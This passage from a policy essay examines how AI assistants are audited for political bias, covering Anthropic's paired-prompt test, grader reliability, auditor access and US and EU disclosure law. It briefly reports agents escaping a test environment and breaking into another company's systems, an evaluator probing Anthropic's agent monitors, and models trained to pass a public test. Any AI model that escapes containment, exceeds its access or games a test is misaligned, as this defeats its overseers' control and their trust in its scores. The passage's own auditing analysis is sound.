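| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic had recently updated Claude's system prompt to ask for even-handedness, while GPT-5 ran without a system prompt, so Claude's lead over GPT-5 may come partly from the set-up. Gemini also ran without one and scored highest, so a high score doesn't require a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably affect the results.

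A model can get full marks for even-handedness by writing two equally one-sided essays, neither of which mentions the other side. That is reasonable if the user asked for one-sided essays. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 had almost the same even-handedness scores, but Claude mentioned the other side in 46 percent of its answers and Grok in 34 percent.

Anthropic released the question pairs and the grader's instructions, so outsiders can rerun the test with a different grader. This is a large advantage over OpenAI's test. Anthropic's headline score doesn't show which side received the worse answers, but anyone who reruns the test can find out by counting. The repository page, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, explains that the company built the pairs from tasks and topics, and outsiders can write new ones in the same way.

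### A Claude model as the judge of Claude

Readers may suspect bias when a company uses its own model as the judge. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, cite research in which language models rated their own writing above other models' work of equal quality. This is less of a problem for Anthropic's test, because if the Claude grader favors Claude's style, it should favor both answers in a pair, and most of the effect cancels out. The grader also scored Gemini and Grok slightly above Claude.

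A grader that shares a political blind spot with the model it grades won't correct for it. If Claude treats "undocumented immigrant" as the neutral term when it writes, it will probably do the same when it grades, and a conservative reader might object to both. Anthropic therefore had other models grade some of the answers. On even-handedness, GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time.

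The 92 percent is less impressive when most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90 percent of the pairs at random would still agree on

0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent

of them. Claude and GPT-5 did better than that, but they may also share blind spots, since both learned from much the same kinds of text. Agreement between them shows that the scoring is consistent, which is not the same as showing that it is fair.

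Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports on 250 prompts that GPT-5 regraded. Claude's and GPT-5's grades differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed because one answer merely remarked that the issue was complex, or because one side got a clearer and more persuasive case. Most people would probably agree with Claude, but Llama's score of 66 percent evidently depends on how strictly the grader applies the instructions.

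People can judge the answers too. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. Human judges have their own politics, but researchers can recruit equal numbers from each party and report their verdicts separately. If Republicans and Democrats both judged the same answer in a pair weaker, neither company could easily blame the result on biased judges. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* mentions feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. Those sessions could supply such judges, though OpenAI would still choose whom to invite.

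Anthropic acknowledges that its test covers mainly American politics, assesses one answer at a time, and gives every pair the same weight regardless of how often people ask about the topic. Timoneda points out that the test, like OpenAI's, also varies the prompt but not the user. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than its predecessor to acknowledge opposing perspectives, but the same model gave Timoneda's strongly conservative users a position far more often than anyone else. A test in which the user has no politics can't detect that difference.

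### How much a score of 98 or 99 percent can hide

Anthropic now reports the test in its system cards, the documents developers publish about testing new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, appeared in September. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent on even-handedness, compared with 94.9 percent for Mythos 5, and refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to convince the user of a position. In the consumer app, with the system prompt, Fable 5.1 performed about as well as other recent Claude models.

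A score of 98.3 percent on 1,350 pairs means about 23 failures. The test averages nine pairs per topic, so a model could fail every pair on abortion and gun control and still get this score if it did well on nearly everything else. Outsiders can find such failures by rerunning the test and scoring each topic separately.

But they may not be rerunning quite the same test. The card says older models' results differ from those in earlier cards because of "routine evaluation updates", and it identifies the judge only as "a Claude grader". Unless Anthropic dates each version of the questions and names the judge, readers can't tell how much of a change between cards comes from the model.

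In October 2026 Anthropic announced even-handedness scores of 99 percent for its Claude 5.5 models. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, found no stated number of prompt pairs, grader or margin of error for those scores. The site ran its own 36 pairs with a judge from outside Anthropic, and the two Claude models it tested passed between 34 and 36 of them. This fits Anthropic's figure but hardly confirms it, because a model that treated only 92 percent of pairs fairly would still pass all 36 about one time in twenty.

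### Training to the test

Once a test is public, a developer can train its model to pass it. Timoneda cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A model rewarded for treating paired requests equally might learn to match the length, headings and number of arguments in its answers, which a grader notices easily, while still choosing weaker arguments for one side.

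Some training toward a test's goal is legitimate. OpenAI says it built its evaluation to "test and train" its models. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude on descriptions of the character it wants, including one of a speaker nobody could identify as liberal or conservative. Such training becomes a problem when a model learns to handle the test questions better than similar questions it hasn't seen.

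A developer can still train on its own test if it keeps the test secret, so secrecy mainly stops outsiders from checking it. If any questions are kept secret, the auditor should hold them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to set their own measures instead of validating the company's, and to protect their criteria against gaming.

An auditor could write 300 new pairs using Anthropic's tasks and topics, then compare the results with those on the public set. Suppose a model passes 98 percent of the 1,350 public pairs but only 90 percent of the new ones. The standard error of the difference is

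√(0.98 × 0.02 / 1,350 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 300) = 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for a gap of eight points. The new pairs might simply be harder. To check, the auditor could give both sets to a model released before Anthropic published its test. If that model also drops eight points, the new questions are harder. If it doesn't, the newer model has probably learned the public ones.

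The new questions don't stay secret for long, because testing a model through the API sends them to the developer's computers. An auditor therefore has to keep writing more.

### From the slant to its source

Even a perfect bias test would not show where a slant came from. For that, an auditor needs to see more of the system. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator sends questions and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access opens up everything, including the weights, and lets the evaluator retrain the model. They also consider separately what an evaluator learns about training data and safeguards.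 Their subject is dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, but an auditor of political bias could use a similar ladder:

| What the auditor can examine | What it could establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Whether there is a slant, on which topics and for which users | Which layer produces it |
| Answers with and without the system prompt | How much the developer's instructions change the slant | Where the rest comes from |
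| Probabilities of the next word | A lean too slight to show in a few answers | Where the lean comes from |
| Models saved at successive training stages | When the slant appeared | What in that stage caused it |
| Rater guidelines, rankings and training data | Which answers the training rewarded | Whether anyone intended the result |
| Staff interviews and internal records | Who made the decisions, and why | Whatever people forget or conceal |

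The easiest next step is to compare answers with and without the system prompt. Anthropic already does this for its system cards, and outsiders can do the same through the API if the developer publishes the current prompt.

Auditors need far fewer answers if they can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words. If a model that must name a party in one word picks the Democrats 55 percent of the time, telling this apart from an even split takes nearly 800 answers by the usual statistical standards. An auditor who can see the probabilities needs to ask only once. This works best if the model answers without reasoning first. Anthropic's Claude grader relies on word probabilities, but GPT-5's weren't available, so Anthropic couldn't calibrate the two graders perfectly. Developers have a reason to withhold these probabilities, because they can help outsiders work out a model's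 size and design, as Charnock and colleagues note.

Saved models would settle more of the argument about causes. Developers can keep copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. Imagine that an auditor puts the same abortion questions to four versions of one model and scores the answers from 0 (ban it) to 10 (no restrictions):

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| After pre-training | 5.3 |
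| After training on example answers | 5.5 |
| After training on raters' rankings | 6.8 |
| The same model with its system prompt | 6.2 |

Most of the shift appeared when the model learned from the rankings, and the system prompt then reversed some of it. An outsider who tested only the finished product would measure 6.2 and might blame the system prompt for a slant that it reduces.

To compare a model across training stages, the auditor needs a format that works at every stage, including just after pre-training, when the model doesn't yet answer questions. Forced choices like Bladon and Bent's work, but they can hide a model's leaning.

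The timing also doesn't prove that the rankings created the lean, since they may have brought out one that the model had picked up earlier but hadn't expressed. To find out, the developer could return to the checkpoint before the ranking stage and train it again with rankings from equal numbers of liberals and conservatives. If the new version scored 5.6 instead of 6.8, the original rankings would be responsible for most of the shift. Repeating this stage on a flagship model could be expensive, and a smaller model, though cheaper to retrain, might not respond in the same way.

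### Inside the ranking stage

The ranking stage also produces a second model, the reward model, which an auditor could test directly. The developer trains it on the raters' rankings to predict how highly people would rate an answer. The main model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

An auditor could give the reward model several hundred pairs of political answers, one on each side of an issue, matched for length, accuracy and quality. If the reward model consistently scored the liberal answers higher, the training was pushing the main model to the left. The auditor wouldn't need either model's weights or any raters' names. Matching the answers would be the hard part, because a reward model might prefer an answer for its clarity rather than its politics.

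A tilt in the rewards could come from the guidelines or from the people applying them. To separate the two, a new panel with equal numbers from each party could rank a sample of the same answers under the same guidelines. If the panel's rankings still tilted left, the guidelines would be the likelier source. If the tilt disappeared, the original raters' politics probably mattered more. Some developers now have a language model do part of the ranking. An auditor could run that model with its instructions, then change a sentence in them and see whether the rankings change.

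None of this would show what anyone intended. A developer may write a guideline against "harmful" answers with racial abuse in mind, and raters may apply it to ordinary arguments for lower immigration. Interviews could reveal whether managers knew about this and chose to leave it. Staff may defend their decisions or remember them badly, so an auditor would also want the emails and meeting notes from the time. Only such evidence could settle the dispute between critics who think developers deliberately built in their politics and those who blame the training text.

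### The access that safety evaluators get

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argued in July 2026 that other kinds of safety evaluators had begun to receive deeper access while bias researchers had not. They asked for checkpoints from successive training stages, continued access to old models, and disclosure of data sources.

Some researchers want to examine a model's internals because, they argue, post-training teaches it to give an unbiased answer without removing the underlying association. In one study they cite, models described African Americans positively when asked directly, but were more likely to assign lower-status jobs to speakers of African American English than to speakers of standard English who had written the same thing. A political equivalent would be a model that describes conservatism fairly on request but gives an essay a lower mark when its author sounds conservative. Neither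 company's published test includes marking essays.

The article is a commentary with no new experiment, and most of its evidence concerns race, gender and similar categories, not politics. One of its three authors owns shares in a company that works on removing bias from machine-learning models, though that company didn't fund the article. But the article's complaint about access fits what has happened since.

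*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which evaluators worked inside a developer's offices. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The chief executives of both developers have since promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

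These visits were also severely limited. At OpenAI, the evaluators couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Safety evaluators have more access than bias researchers, but the difference is smaller than the phrase "employee-like access" might suggest.

Developers could reasonably say that agents breaking into other companies' computers are a more urgent problem than biased answers about taxes. That would justify giving safety evaluators priority, but not giving bias researchers nothing, especially since much of what they need is easier to provide than access to the company's live systems.

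### What developers risk by opening up

Developers' main worry is their intellectual property. A visitor who reads training data or rater guidelines learns how the company makes its product, and one who works on site may see other secrets by accident. To reduce this risk, a company can show documents in a supervised room, bar visitors from taking copies, and give them temporary accounts with access to only the files they need. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that on-site work can be safer than remote access for the most sensitive material, because the company controls the room and the computers.

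Confidentiality agreements are less effective at protecting knowledge that people carry in their heads. An auditor who visits OpenAI in March and Anthropic in May may accidentally reveal to Anthropic which training method OpenAI has abandoned. A cooling-off period, during which the auditor can't work for a competitor, would help. But few people have the skills for this work, and long waits would leave even fewer available. For bias audits, showing auditors only the political material makes more sense.

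Security is a more serious objection to sharing checkpoints. A model saved before post-training may not have learned to refuse requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, which would make it valuable to a thief. But the auditor doesn't need a copy. The developer can keep the checkpoint on its own computers, accept only questions from a list both sides have agreed on, and record every query. Under those terms, letting an auditor ask 500 questions about immigration and taxes poses very little danger. Letting an auditor retrain the model is riskier, but the developer could do the retraining itself while the auditor watches.

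Employees would also have to spend time finding the checkpoints, explaining the files and supervising the visitor. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest using standard contracts and having one employee coordinate each visit. Developers could also save the same set of checkpoints and ranking samples for every major model, which would be much easier than reconstructing them two years later.

Developers may also fear what an auditor will find. They should have to accept that risk, and the confidentiality terms must not remove it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would let the developer read a report before publication and black out narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers if a deletion affected the conclusions.

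### When the developer chooses the auditor

The more access an auditor has, the more the auditor depends on the company that grants it. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, describe the same problem with driverless cars. Public crash reports don't show how far the cars drove, so researchers can't calculate a crash rate from them. A study of Waymo's cars did calculate one, but it used mileage data from Waymo, which had an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues don't dismiss such studies, but they want the definitions and assumptions disclosed and the results independently replicated where possible.

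OpenAI's estimate for live traffic has the same weakness, since only OpenAI has the conversations. An outside firm hired to repeat the calculation would mostly be checking OpenAI's arithmetic if OpenAI supplied the sample and the definition of bias. Hiring a firm would help if it could draw its own sample and write its own definition.

An auditor paid by the developer may not get another contract after reporting an embarrassing slant. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and impose cooling-off periods on people moving between developers and auditing firms. They also call for payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. For example, developers might pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign the auditors.

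A common fund would not remove the dependence entirely, because access is itself valuable. A university researcher who takes no money from Anthropic may still want to be invited back, because their career has come to rely on rare data. Fixed terms would help, since a developer that had agreed to admit auditors for three years couldn't end their access after the first bad report.

Political audits need one more protection, because readers will also question the auditor's own politics. Conservative and liberal researchers could agree on the questions and scoring rules before seeing any data. A team inside the company would then run the test and give both groups the same results. If the groups disagreed, readers could see whether the dispute was about the model's answers or about what counts as bias.

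## What the law makes developers disclose, and to whom

A developer can end a voluntary arrangement with an auditor after one embarrassing report, but not a legal duty to disclose. American law requires very little public disclosure about the politics of AI assistants. The federal government asks developers for some information as a customer, and its consumer protection agency has proposed treating hidden ideological aims as deception. European law gives researchers rights of their own, though legislators wrote them with social networks and search engines in mind.

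### What federal agencies ask before they buy

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires the language models that agencies buy to answer factual questions truthfully and to be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. Developers therefore have some reason to disclose such judgments, since hiding them would violate the neutrality requirement.

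In memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), White House budget director Russell Vought told agencies how to apply the order. Every new contract for a language model must include terms on the two principles. Where practicable, agencies should also add the terms to existing contracts before extending them. National security systems are exempt.

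An agency must ask the seller for four things. It may ask for more if the planned use seems to call for it, for example because the model will answer questions from the public. These are the four compulsory items and the optional ones that matter most for political bias:

| What the seller provides | Must the agency ask? | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Which uses the developer forbids |
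| Model, system or data card | Yes | A summary of training, known risks and test scores |
| Tutorials and other user guides | Yes | Very little |
| A way to report biased answers | Yes | Very little, unless somebody publishes the reports |
| System prompts | No | How the model should handle disputed or incomplete facts |
| Types of output that filters restrict | No | Whether a filter could explain a refusal |
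| Results and methods of bias tests | No | How the developer arrived at its scores |
| Changes made to comply with other governments' rules | No | Whether a state or foreign law has altered the answers |
| Changes made by a reseller | No | Whether the slant comes from the developer at all |

Large developers already publish most of the compulsory items, so an outside researcher learns almost nothing new from them. The optional items are much closer to what an auditor needs. Vought's example of a bias test is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", which is the design Anthropic uses. The item about other governments could also fill part of the gap the Oversight Board found when it requested information. But that item covers only changes made to comply with a regulation, so a developer wouldn't have to mention a ministry's informal request.

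Only the agency sees the answers, and Vought doesn't require agencies to publish them. A researcher could request them under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and a company that has always kept its filter rules private would have a good case for withholding them. The agency may not learn much either. Agencies often buy models through resellers, and Vought acknowledges that what a reseller can supply depends on the developer's willingness to help.

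Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, making sellers disclose "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights". Agencies lose little without the weights, since no official could find a political slant by reading billions of numbers. A leak would also expose the seller's whole product. But a seller might say that "sensitive technical data" includes its guidelines for raters, and an agency could learn far more from those about why a model leans politically.

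Vought tells agencies to make the requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a seller refuses to correct a breach. Agencies also had until March 11, 2026, to set up a way for their staff to report answers that violate the principles. Those reports would show researchers what people using a model for real work considered biased, but Vought doesn't ask agencies to publish them.

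There is little public evidence of how agencies have applied the memo. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, proposed a standard AI clause that included the two principles, but the proposal doesn't show what any developer has handed over. The memo will also lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, so researchers can't plan a study of several elections around it.

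### The case against hidden steering

The procurement rules apply only to companies that sell to the government. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against deceptive business practices, proposed a policy that would apply to every company marketing an AI system to Americans. Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to issue such a policy. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said companies that distort their systems' answers to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives could be breaking the law against deceptive practices.

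Under a legal test from the 1980s, a company deceives consumers if it makes a claim or omits information in a way that is likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that matters to their decisions. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) describes how the FTC applies this test to AI. Anthropic has marketed Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", and xAI has called Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC infers from statements like these that the whole industry has promised that an assistant will aim for the best answer its technology and resources allow.

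Consumers rely on that promise, the FTC argues, citing a figure that more than 90 percent of users don't check an assistant's answers. If a developer secretly trains its model to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices" in the facts, the product no longer does what the advertising said, and users have no way to notice. This is true whether the developer wants to advance a cause, quieten public criticism or comply with a state law. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, reported that even training a chatbot not to discriminate against particular groups could violate consumer law. Ordinary factual errors don't, because the developer didn't intend them.

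Developers can avoid the charge by telling users what the assistant is designed to do. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the notice must be prominent enough to change what users expect, so a line in the terms of service is not enough. The further the assistant departs from what users would otherwise expect, the more prominent and lasting the notice must be. In principle, then, the FTC would let a company sell a progressive or conservative assistant as long as it told users about the slant.

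The FTC's reasoning is strongest in a case like Grok's hidden instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Someone who had bought a "truth-seeking" assistant and asked it who spreads misinformation would have received an answer that left out some of the evidence. That customer didn't get what xAI advertised, whether or not Musk or Trump does spread misinformation.

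The proposal could also make some existing promises enforceable, such as OpenAI's promise about objectivity in ChatGPT's system messages. If an insider revealed a system message that broke this promise, the FTC could treat the promise as a false claim about a product. The proposal might also lead developers to promise less, since a company can't violate a behaviour specification it hasn't published. Auditors would then lose the document that allowed them to test the assistant's behaviour precisely.

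The commissioners voted 2 to 0 to release the FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) for public comment. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal, and no final version seems to have followed. Even in a final statement, the FTC would only be explaining how it intends to use an existing law, and the courts would decide whether its reading of that law was right.

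### Who would judge accuracy?

Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, supports parts of the proposal in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). Sayyed agrees that AI companies have no exemption from consumer law, that their motives don't matter and that fine print can't cure a misleading advertisement. But Sayyed finds very little evidence for the rest of the proposal. People who don't check answers are relying on them, but that doesn't show what they believe about how developers train models. The FTC also admits that assistants usually pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this.

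Slogans are also weak evidence of a promise, because the law treats vague boasts as "puffery", which reasonable people don't take literally. "Meet your thinking partner" is probably puffery. According to Sayyed, the claim that companies secretly train models to distort facts rests on one news story about an employee's remarks. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* adds that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and that the real one concerned a company's claim that its chatbot could replace customer service staff.

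Surveys could show what people understand the advertising to mean. Sayyed also points out that the FTC can order companies to supply information for a study. It could use that power to collect the system prompts and rater guidelines of every large developer, which no outside researcher has managed to do. Researchers would still see only what the FTC chose to publish.

The most serious objection, raised by organisations that often disagree, is that an official would have to judge which answers are accurate. In their joint *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), three digital rights groups imagine the same policy applied to newspapers, where hardly anybody would call it consumer protection. In their example, an agency announces that newspapers claim to report the truth and that readers rely on them, so a paper that puts an undisclosed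 ideology ahead of accuracy must change its editing or print a disclaimer.

In a similar case in 2004, campaigners asked the FTC to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) recount in *Comments of TechFreedom* that the FTC's Republican chairman, Timothy Muris, refused because there was no way to assess the complaint without assessing the content of the news. They conclude that the FTC can't police claims of objectivity without policing objectivity itself.

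That is right about a slogan like Fox's, but it doesn't cover every case the FTC might bring. Some hidden instructions are much easier to judge than others:

| Hidden instruction | How the FTC would probably treat it | What it would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore sources that criticise the company's owner | As deceptive | That the instruction existed and changed answers |
| Correct "historical injustices" in the facts | As deceptive | The same, and probably what the correct facts are |
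| Always present both sides on abortion | Unclear | That users expected something else |
| Refuse to help with cyberattacks | As exempt | Nothing |

The FTC could assess the instruction about the owner without ruling on politics. Sayyed wants to limit the policy to cases like this, where someone can check whether the system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided particular data. The FTC would then leave alone the viewpoint or persuasiveness of advice and opinion, where there is no single correct answer. The narrower proposal would be much easier to defend, but it would no longer address most conservative complaints.

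The examples in the FTC's draft lean in one political direction. They include "equity", historical injustices and the avoidance of unequal outcomes between groups, while the exemptions cover cybersecurity and refusals to produce unlawful content. Sayyed observes that an undisclosed safety refusal also steers users away from what they wanted. If steering for the listed goals needs disclosure, so do safety refusals, unless the FTC can show that consumers expect only the refusals. Consumers may well expect them, but the FTC offers no evidence that they do.

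Developers could change their assistants' answers in response to this even if no case reaches court. Suppose a company is deciding how its assistant should answer questions about systemic racism. It knows from the FTC's examples which answer the current government prefers. Moving the answer a little in that direction costs nothing, while defending the old answer could mean years of legal fees. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects companies to align themselves with "the views of the administration of the day". A later FTC might instead decide that an assistant that stresses biological sex is inaccurate. The digital rights groups say a future FTC could do the same with climate science and vaccine safety.

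In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to demand internal records after reports that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the rankings might violate consumer protection law. Such a ranking is an opinion, so it is hard to say what an accurate answer would have been. Repeated testing could show whether a chatbot's answers changed after such a letter, but not whether the letter was the reason.

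Cato's comment also gives a weaker example. After the government blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 model on security grounds, Anthropic re-released it with stronger safeguards, and the new version sent some questions to less capable models. Cato suggests that the FTC would have to call this deceptive, but the exemption for cybersecurity addresses at least part of that concern.

Some critics share the FTC's dislike of state AI laws. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) backs federal action against a patchwork of state rules but opposes "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) also welcomes the call for a national framework.

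Among state laws, the FTC mainly targets Colorado's, which regulates automated decisions in areas such as hiring. The FTC argues that the law could push developers to distort accurate answers to avoid liability for unequal results, and that federal law overrides it where the two conflict. ACLU (2026) replies that choosing whom to hire is conduct, which governments may regulate, whereas choosing what a chatbot writes is usually speech. Sayyed argues that if disclosing a practice keeps it from being deceptive, a company can obey Colorado's law and tell its users that it does, so the state and federal laws don't conflict.

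Colorado has since replaced the version of the law that xAI challenged in April 2026. The new version, which takes effect in January 2027, requires that people be told about automated decisions that affect them, but it does not help researchers who study assistants' answers to political questions.

### When disclosure becomes compelled speech

The First Amendment also protects companies from compelled speech, which limits every disclosure law an American legislature might write for AI developers, including laws with no political purpose.

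Courts are more lenient when the government requires advertisers to disclose facts. In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require such ads to mention those costs. It has since limited the rule to "purely factual and uncontroversial information". In 2018 it sided with pregnancy centres that objected to a California law requiring them to post a notice about state-funded abortions. Outside this rule, the government usually has to show that a requirement is narrowly designed to serve an important purpose, and it often fails.

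*X Corp. v. Bonta* is the most relevant case for political bias. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report twice a year to the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about each. X Corp. sued, and in 2024 a federal appeals court held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional because it would make a company "convey the company's policy views on intensely debated and politically fraught topics". California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the requirement, but the law's duty to post terms of service remained.

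Lawmakers could easily write an AI version of the provision that failed, by requiring each developer to define political bias, explain how it handles such bias and report how often its assistant shows it. A court could see that as the same demand. The duty that survived suggests a safer approach, requiring developers to publish rules they have already written for their own use.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF favour this kind of disclosure. They think a law requiring developers to publish system prompts might survive, because the text already exists and publishing it doesn't commit anyone to a new opinion. They cite a 2026 study in which 89 percent of participants supported at least some openness about system prompts. They are more doubtful about compulsory test scores, since researchers don't yet agree on what many of the tests measure. Applied to the things auditors want,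 their reasoning gives roughly this order:

| What a law might require | The developer's likely objection | How strong it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Version numbers and dates of changes | Cost | Weak |
| The system prompt | The text is the company's own expression, and rivals could copy it | Moderate |
| Sources of training data | Trade secrets | Depends on the detail |
| Scores on a political bias test chosen by the state | The company must describe itself in the state's terms | Strong |
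| A statement of the company's ideological aims | The company must profess an opinion | Very strong |

The FTC's disclosure defence comes close to the bottom row. The three groups object that it would make a company announce that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy, even if the company believes it did not. Sayyed thinks a factual description in the company's own words would avoid this problem. But the company could then write "balances accuracy with safety and fairness", and an auditor would learn nothing from that.

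### Trade secrets in court

Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites, where anyone can read it. This requirement is a test of the trade-secret objection. The summary covers the sources or owners of the datasets, the kinds and rough amount of data, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of it. It also covers data used for later fine-tuning, which matters because the post-training data that Ceron and colleagues examined leaned further left than the web text.

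xAI sued just before the law took effect. It argued that California was taking its trade secrets, compelling it to speak and failing to say clearly what the law required. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on. xAI had described in general terms how a dataset could be a valuable secret, without showing that the summary would force it to reveal one. That was a preliminary ruling, and a more specific argument might still succeed.

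A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients in order of quantity and allowed the state to publish the lists. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck the law down as a taking of the companies' trade secrets. A requirement to list every dataset, with its share of training, might be open to the same challenge. The summary California requires is less detailed, which makes it easier to defend but less useful. A description such as "publicly available web pages" might satisfy a court, but it wouldn't help anyone find out whether a model was trained on more progressive than conservative argument.

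A legislature can reduce the risk by requiring developers to send the detailed version to a regulator in confidence. Researchers would then depend on the regulator to examine it well and report honestly. For political bias, that would mean trusting an official who belongs to one political side or answers to it. Letting approved researchers from outside government read the detailed version would help, but no American law yet gives them that right for AI models.

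### Bills on political bias

The closest thing to a compulsory political bias audit is a draft federal bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released in March 2026. It would require independent audits of high-risk AI systems for discrimination based on political affiliation. The bill would probably cover a system that rejected job applicants for their party membership, but an assistant that praised one party's tax plan more warmly might not count as high-risk or discriminatory. And if only the developer and a government agency saw the full audit, outside researchers would have another score they couldn't check.

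A compulsory audit of an assistant's opinions would also face the First Amendment problem, because the state would have to define political bias and make developers measure themselves by its definition. The America First Policy Institute's proposal partly avoids this by letting companies choose their own values and asking them to publish those values and the tests they already have. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models also requires developers to publish safety plans, but these cover catastrophic risks, not political slant.

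The White House may limit what states can do. The December 2025 order that led to the FTC's proposal also told officials to look for state disclosure laws that might violate the First Amendment, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a single national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. A national standard would spare researchers fifty sets of documents, but if it required little, it could replace California's summary with something even less informative. The administration's position is awkward because its own purchasing memo lets agencies ask developers for more about system prompts and bias tests than California requires anyone to publish.

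### What European researchers can demand

Europe's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to a company's data, which no American rule does. The right applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union, once the European Commission has formally designated them. A separate law, the AI Act, covers AI models.

| Rule | What the company must provide | Who sees it |
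|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, vetted access | Internal data needed to study a serious risk to society | Researchers approved by a national regulator |
| Digital Services Act, public data | Data that anyone can see on the service | Qualifying researchers, including those at nonprofits |
| AI Act, training summary | The main sources of training data | Everyone |
| AI Act, technical documentation | Training methods and design choices | Regulators, on request |
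| AI Act, information for customers | What the model can and can't do | Companies that build on the model |

Vetted access under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is the most valuable of these for an auditor. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. The study must concern a "systemic risk" in the Union, which under the law includes harm to elections and public debate. A study of how an assistant treats German parties could qualify, but one about an American Senate race could not.

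If the regulator approves, it sends the company a request for the data. The company has 15 days to ask for changes if it says it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. It must then propose another way to provide what the researcher needs. This is better than a voluntary programme because the company can't ignore the application and has to give its reasons to a regulator. The detailed rules took effect only in October 2025, so there has been little time to see how well they work.

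It is less clear whether the law covers AI assistants. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the Union in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. As of early 2026, the Commission was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT. If it designates only the search feature, researchers and OpenAI will probably disagree about which answers count as search, because ChatGPT may answer a question about a candidate by searching the web, by using what it learned in training, or both.

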